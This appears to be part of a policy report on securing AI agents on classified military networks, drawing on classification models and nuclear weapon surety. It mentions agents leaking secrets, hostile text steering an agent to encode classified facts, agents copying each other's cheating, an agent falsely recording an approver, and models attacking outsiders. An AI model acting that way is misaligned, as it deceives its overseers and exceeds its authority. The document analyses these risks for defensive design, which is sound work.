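An agent can leak classified information just by searching for public data. Suppose the secret agent starts an unclassified subagent to look up how quickly the port could repair its cranes after a missile strike. The answer is public, but the question shows the subagent and whoever runs the search engine what the agent knows. Under the model, asking a question counts as writing. One remedy is to copy public data up to the secret network through a diode and let the secret agent search the copy.

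An agent can also reveal a secret without reading any classified file. Suppose a unit could be going to any of 40 countries. An order for malaria tablets narrows the list to 12, a request for Portuguese interpreters leaves Angola and Mozambique, and a payment for dock space on the Indian Ocean leaves only Mozambique. Every record is unclassified, so Bell and LaPadula's rules allow an agent to read them all and write down the destination. A person with the same access could also do this, but would have to think to look, while an agent that answers questions about supplies may combine the records while answering one. Designers can limit how many kinds of record one agent can search, but it is hard to know in advance which combinations are dangerous.

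### Software that helps set the labels

All of these rules depend on correct labels. In October 2026 the Pentagon decided to test AI for managing them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memo in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg orders a small deployment within six months of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

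That phrase could mean that software makes the decisions or only stores the ones people make. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions about which models it would use.

The case for automation is strong. The Air Force's notice to industry described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than 2,000 working years to get through it. Over-classification can also keep allies and other units from getting information they need.

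But there would be more mistakes too. If software reviewed the whole backlog and wrongly cleared one page in 1,000, it would expose 140,000 pages. Josh Wallin of the think tank CNAS told DefenseScoop that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an enemy could piece together a secret from separately declassified facts. A reviewer that looks at one page at a time would miss the malaria tablets for the same reason.

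A wrong label also disables the other safeguards. If ACME marked the missile report unclassified, every agent could read it and every guard would let it through. An officer should therefore approve any decision to lower a label, while software could safely raise one and let a person correct any mistake later.

### Untrusted data moving upwards

Bell and LaPadula's rules stop secrets from leaking but don't keep bad data out of the secret network. They let an agent read a doctored web page and let an unclassified program write to a secret file. A one-way data diode would carry the hostile text up to the secret network, where it might influence an agent with more powerful tools.

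Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, proposed the opposite rules in 1977 to protect the integrity of data, meaning its trustworthiness. If the more secret networks also hold the more trusted data, the two models conflict:

| Action | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Read from a lower level | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Write to a lower level | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Read from a higher level | Forbidden | Allowed |
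| Write to a higher level | Allowed | Forbidden |

A system that enforced both would confine every agent to its own level, and no intelligence service could work that way. Designers can instead let in data from lower levels if they label its source and restrict its effects, as CaMeL does. The two dangers can also combine, because hostile text that reaches an agent at the secret level might instruct it to hide a classified fact in an unclassified order, for instance through the choice of a pickup time. This is another reason to show the officer who releases the order where each part of it came from.

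### Whose authority the agent uses

When a clerk asks an agent to reschedule the trucks, the agent needs an account on the transport system. If it uses the clerk's account, it can do everything she can, including things unrelated to the trucks, and the log won't show whether she or the agent made a change. Giving the agent its own account solves both problems, but the agent may then be able to open files that the clerk can't.

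Designers can combine the two. The agent has its own identity, and each request also names the person it is working for. The system grants only what the agent, the person and the task all permit:

*allowed* = *agent's permissions* ∩ *person's permissions* ∩ *task's permissions*

Under the security principle of least privilege, a program gets no more access than its job requires. For example, an agent may be allowed to read all secret transport files, while the clerk using it may read only unclassified ones. If the clerk's task concerns trucks, the agent gets only the unclassified truck schedules.

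Access should also expire. If a thief steals a key at a random moment before it expires, a one-year key will work for another six months on average, and a 30-minute key for another 15 minutes. Short-lived keys also stop an agent from keeping permissions it needed only for last month's job.

A useful log entry records who made the request, which agent carried it out, what the agent read and who approved the result. The agent must not be able to edit the entry. The log of a secret session also contains secret information, so it has to stay at that classification level, and investigators at an unclassified office may see only part of what happened.

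### The confused deputy

Checking the person's permissions also protects against the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A computer company's compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, had permission to write to the directory that held the billing records. A customer who had no right to change the billing file told the compiler to save its output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

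The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives an example in which a company lets an AI procurement agent use its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The company is slow to notice because these actions are logged as the work of a trusted agent.

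An agent on a classified network could reveal secrets in response to an ordinary question. For example, a truck driver might ask a scheduling agent why his pickup has moved. The agent finds the reason in a report he isn't cleared to read and tells him about the missiles described there. This requires no hacking, and the driver may not know he has done anything wrong. If the system checked the driver's permissions as well as the agent's, the agent could not open the report for him.

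This check is weaker against hostile instructions in a document. If an agent working for a cleared officer follows them and requests a secret file, the request looks legitimate because the officer's permissions cover that file. The system also needs to track whether the instruction came from the officer or from a document.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

The Australian directorate wrote its guidance with the US agencies CISA and NSA (the National Security Agency) and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend most of the measures above: a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, a register used to block unknown agents, keys that expire when the job ends, a fresh permission check for every request, and logs that agents can't write to. They also want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Similar advice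 followed in July, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for live monitoring and ways to halt agents, and in August, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing and tight access controls, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The agencies' recommendation to have redundant agents check one another's outputs is less convincing, because agents built on the same model may share a fault, and in Vaid's experiments they copied one another's cheating.

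The agencies, which include the Pentagon's NSA, advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". CISA (2026) released the guidance on 1 May, the day the Pentagon announced its agreements for secret and top secret networks.

The Pentagon could reply that the agencies wrote for governments and companies in general, and that its classified networks have vetted users and no open connection to the internet. It may also limit the models there to answering questions. These measures protect against outsiders, but they do little to stop an agent with a legitimate account from putting a secret in the wrong document. If the Pentagon has decided that its controls justify an exception, it should be able to describe them to Congress, which is much of what Warren asked.

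### The price of separation

Agents are useful largely because they can combine sources, but each source they add makes the result harder to share. Suppose each document an agent consults has an independent 5% chance of being secret. An answer drawn from three documents then has a 14% chance of including a secret one, and an answer drawn from 20 has a 64% chance. If the answer takes the highest classification label among its sources, the most thorough answers will tend to be available to the fewest people. A person can lower the label when the secret document turns out not to matter, but that review takes up some of the time the agent saved.

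American intelligence agencies have been harmed both by sharing too little information and by sharing too much. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that their failure to share information had helped the hijackers escape notice, and the government gave more people access to its secret networks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst in Iraq, used her ordinary access to one of these networks to copy hundreds of thousands of documents, which WikiLeaks published. An AI agent with equally broad access could read all of those documents in the course of its work.

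A reasonable compromise is to run most agents at the lowest classification level that suits their job and make them request each secret source separately. A smaller number can run at the highest level, combine all the sources, and send down only short messages in a fixed form, such as a time and a place, after an officer approves them. This would work for the trucks, but not for an analyst on an unclassified network who needs to know why the port is dangerous.

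The officer can also disguise the reason for an order. In the Second World War, the Allies learned the routes of Axis supply ships from decoded messages. Before attacking, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the crews to see, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. In the port example, the officer might announce urgent repairs to the road and move the trucks on Wednesday. If no cover story is good enough, she has to weigh the drivers' lives against the risk to the source.

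## Nuclear weapon safety rules as a model for agent permissions

Since the 1940s, the people who look after US nuclear weapons have worked to prevent mistakes that can't be undone. Their system, called nuclear surety, covers all the measures that keep the weapons safe, secure and under control. Designers could copy several of these measures when setting permissions for AI agents.

### Always and never

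According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. Each requirement makes the other harder to meet, since a lock that stops a thief could also jam in a war.

The "never" half has numerical limits. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any accident such as a crash or fire. Nobody could confirm the second limit by testing, because 95% confidence would require about three million accidents without a detonation. Designers instead use parts whose behaviour they can predict from physics, and combine safeguards that fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each fail in one accident out of 1,000,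 and they fail independently, both will fail in one accident out of a million.

The Department of Energy, which builds the warheads, makes this independence a rule. Its August order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), requires work on a weapon to have one measure that interrupts each credible path to an unintended detonation, and a second that still works if the first fails. Neither department promises perfect safety, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines "prevent" as only minimising the possibility of an event.

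### What each safeguard prevents

If a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashes and burns, stray electricity from a broken cable could reach the detonators. Designers therefore enclose the critical parts in a barrier, and a switch called a strong link controls the electrical path through it. The switch lets current through only after it receives a unique signal, a complex pattern of long and short pulses that no accident should produce. Any other pattern locks it in the safe position.

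A hot enough fire would destroy both the barrier and the strong link. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the bomb needs in order to detonate and that fails much sooner. In a hypothetical bomb whose weak link fails at 200°C and whose strong link survives to 600°C, the bomb could no longer detonate by the time the fire was hot enough to break the strong link.

Modern nuclear weapons have two strong links with different patterns. A person must enter the first pattern, which signals human intent, and the weapon cannot store it. The second usually comes from sensors that detect a launch. A ballistic missile leaves and re-enters the atmosphere in a predictable way, and a warhead in a burning lorry does not move like that.

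Other safeguards prevent people from using a weapon without authorisation. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Missile crews also need a code from outside, which they receive only after the president authorises an attack. A thief with a stolen bomb, or a crew that decided to start a war, would lack the code.

The two-person rule guards against one person's mistake or malice. The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at almost every operation with a weapon, and both must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. People with access to secret information about how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards cannot serve on a two-person team that has access to a weapon.

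Officials also screen everyone who works with the weapons. They check each person's security clearance, health, personnel file and qualifications, interview them, and keep evaluating them for as long as they hold the job.

### The same safeguards for an agent

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Permission for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | One person's mistake or malice | Two qualified officers approve any irreversible act, and a second agent does not count as an officer |
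| Permissive action link | Use by someone without authority | The release tool needs an authorisation code that the agent never holds |
| Unique signal | An accident that resembles an order | The tool accepts only a digital signature, never text such as "approved" |
| Launch sensors | Arming where no launch has taken place | Instruments that the agent cannot alter confirm the time and place |
| Weak link | Detonation after other safeguards are damaged | The agent loses its access if its log or its gateway stops working |
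| Personnel screening | Access by unfit or disloyal people | Testers approve one version for one job and keep evaluating it |

The most valuable rule to copy is that the weapon cannot store the signal that a human intends to use it. An agent that held a release code might use it after misreading an order or obeying hostile text. If the code exists only on cards that officers carry, the agent cannot produce it by reasoning.

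The Department of Energy also ranks its safety measures. Engineers should remove a hazard if they can, build a physical barrier if they can't, and rely on procedures only where a barrier is impractical. For an agent, this means giving it no weapon release tool or, if that isn't possible, using a program to block unapproved requests to the tool. Written instructions come last, although they are tempting because they are the quickest to produce.

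Nuclear rules and current AI policy conflict over updates. The Department of Defense manual requires recertification after any software change that could weaken surety, while Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. A force could meet both demands if it kept the program that controls weapon release separate from the agent and wrote it in conventional code. Testers would still have to check how well a new model plans, but the control program would not have changed.

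Commanders may depart from most nuclear safety rules in an emergency, but even then nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. Designers of agent permissions could likewise mark in advance the few limits that no commander can relax.

### A strike package the agent cannot release

If a commander wants to destroy a railway bridge that carries supplies to the enemy's front line, an agent may prepare the strike package, which sets out the aircraft, weapons, routes and timings, but must not release it.

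1. The agent can read target files, weather reports and aircraft records. It can write only to a folder of drafts, and it has no tool that sends orders to a unit.
2. It drafts a package with four aircraft, eight bombs, two aim points and a window from 02:00 to 02:40.
3. A conventional program freezes the draft and calculates its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
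4. Two officers review the frozen package on separate terminals. One opens the original imagery to check the target, and the other checks the weapons and the likely harm to civilians. Each signs the fingerprint with a key on a personal card.
5. The release program confirms that two different authorised officers have signed the same fingerprint, that the window is open and that neither aim point is on the no-strike list. It then sends the orders.
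6. Before the crews can arm their bombs, each aircraft's own navigation system must place it inside the assigned area.
7. The signatures expire at 02:40, or earlier if the release program loses contact with its log.

At 01:30 a new image shows that one aim point is 40 metres off, and the agent corrects it. The correction may well be right, but the fingerprint no longer matches, so both officers have to review the package and sign again. Hostile text instructing the agent to attack at once has no effect, because the agent has no attack tool. The agent could write in the record that a colonel has approved the package, as Gemini falsely listed a manager as an approver in a 2026 experiment, but the release program will find no signature.

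These safeguards don't correct bad evidence. Suppose refugees have camped under the bridge and the agent doesn't show the officers the report about them. Both officers sign, every check passes, and the bombs hit the camp. The officers also need direct access to the sources, and a conventional program could show them every report filed about the site since analysts last reviewed it.

The agent could also put pressure on the officers by acting before they decide. If it had permission to move tankers and jam radars in preparation, the officers might feel it was too late to refuse. An irreversibility budget could limit those earlier steps.

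### How an agent differs from a bomb

An agent that is blocked might look for another way to achieve its goal, unlike lightning that fails to open a strong link. An agent without a release tool could send the bridge's coordinates to an allied unit that has its own authority to fire. In the cyber tests of 2026, models attacked outsiders after failing to reach their assigned targets. Designers therefore need to control every tool that could produce the same effect. The Department of Energy requires two safeguards on each credible path, but this rule is hard to apply when nobody can list all the paths.

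Inspectors can test old strong links for wear and replace the bad ones, but an agent's certification can go out of date unnoticed as its memory grows.

Agents also write the documents that their supervisors read, so unlike a bomb, they can persuade people, even without intending to manipulate them. A summary that opens with the best evidence and leaves the doubts for the last paragraph will push a tired officer towards approval. A fixed form could help if it began with the age of each source and the case against the strike, written by someone other than the agent.

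The biggest practical difference between nuclear weapons and agents is the number of decisions. A nuclear weapon has one decisive moment, but an agent might make 1,000 tool calls a day. If two officers each spent a minute on every call, they would need 33 hours between them. Even a rule that covered only strikes would have required 680 signatures a day at the average pace of the Iran campaign. An officer who has signed 500 sound packages has little reason to expect a fault in the next one, and may stop looking. Nuclear crews do not face this problem with real launch orders, which have never become routine.

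Strict locks can also help an enemy. The Department of Energy lists "denial of authorized use" as a separate threat. If a release program locked itself after three bad signatures, an intruder could send three and ground the aircraft.

### When the nuclear safeguards failed

People have also skipped checks in the routine work of storing and moving nuclear weapons. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying nuclear warheads onto a bomber, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles along the way, but nobody noticed for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing.

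The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one bomb went through most of its arming steps as if the crew had dropped it. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' non-nuclear parts, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Sandia's later work on such accidents led to modern strong and weak links.

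None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which is encouraging but statistically weak evidence of safety. Not every accident involved a complete weapon, and even if all of them had, 32 accidents without an explosion would be compatible with a risk of 9% per accident. The limit of one in a million rests on engineering analysis and component tests.

Codes can also fail. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied using that code. Software teams are also tempted to weaken safeguards to avoid delay. For example, an officer in a hurry might leave a signing card in the reader all night.

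The political scientist Scott Sagan made the broadest criticism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses in US nuclear forces. He drew on Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to step in. In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence (probably a bear) and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

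Sagan also argued that safeguards can create new dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to check whether a sudden silence from the base meant a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a bomber on that mission crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the accident could have looked like a Soviet attack.

In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan gave three reasons why adding more guards may not add security: one fault can defeat them all, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. All three could apply to the officers who approve the bridge strike. Suppose each of two officers misses one in ten of the serious faults that the evidence could reveal. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of those faults. But if the agent leaves out the evidence needed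 to detect 5% of all serious faults, about 6% get through. A third officer given the same evidence would reduce that only to about 5%.

Defenders of the nuclear system can reply that it has never allowed an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, and that engineers improved it after accidents like Goldsboro. Sagan answers that luck played a part, and that military organisations learn too little from their mistakes because they have reasons to hide them. The safeguards in his cases were of some use, since a switch and an officer on a runway stopped two disasters. But his cases are a good reason not to assume that an agent is safe because its permissions resemble nuclear safety rules.

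### A template for a few actions

Nuclear weapon safety rules are a suitable model for agent actions that are catastrophic, impossible to undo, rare and easy to define in advance. Examples would include releasing weapons outside an agreed plan, entering a neutral country's networks and removing a hospital from a no-strike list. If five such requests came up in a day and two officers each spent half an hour on every request, the reviews would take five hours of staff time. That is manageable, and five requests are few enough for the officers to read each one properly.

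Routine work needs less demanding controls. An agent that sorts maintenance records or reschedules trucks can run under ordinary access limits, with stop and undo functions and people checking a random sample of its work. Requiring two signatures each time a truck is rescheduled would waste time and teach officers to sign without reading, a habit that could carry over to more important requests.

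Self-defence fits neither approach well. A ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, too little time for a two-person review. Commanders can instead authorise the system in advance to fire only at objects above a certain speed that are heading for the ship. The launch sensor is still a useful model, because the weapon itself can check those conditions.

Nuclear weapon safety rules also don't address disasters that build up from small steps, so a force that adopted similar locks for agents would still need irreversibility budgets and people who monitor the whole mission.

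### Promises about human control of nuclear weapons

The president alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Defense instruction. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, declares as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It only states policy and sets no penalties, and no later statute appears to go further. Section 1638 also doesn't stop software from influencing the decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to a reported attack might rely on a summary that an agent wrote, and the order would still satisfy that principle if people carried it out.

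In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it did not define human control or provide for inspections.

The US and China addressed military AI more generally in 2026. In September, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. After President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

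As Bessent described it, the new agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons but requires less, since a person can be "involved" in a strike without having much control over it. His reported remarks did not mention nuclear use, so it is unclear whether the two leaders also reaffirmed the Lima statement. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the new agreement will work.

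Russia joined the United States and China in a separate declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. The three presidents said nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired in February without a successor.

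Governments readily disavow machines that would decide by themselves to launch nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing them, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper is still fairly optimistic about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so rules made now would stay relevant for years. This argument is more convincing for nuclear forces, which must certify their software, than for the rest of the Pentagon, where staff have taken up agents quickly.

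Perry World House also points out that commercial AI standards and tests are partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than secret military programmes. Governments could similarly borrow a specific rule from nuclear surety by promising that no AI system will hold or enter the signal for human intent. That promise would be harder to reinterpret than a general one about human involvement. But countries still couldn't verify it without inspecting one another's weapons and command systems, which nuclear powers keep among their closest secrets.
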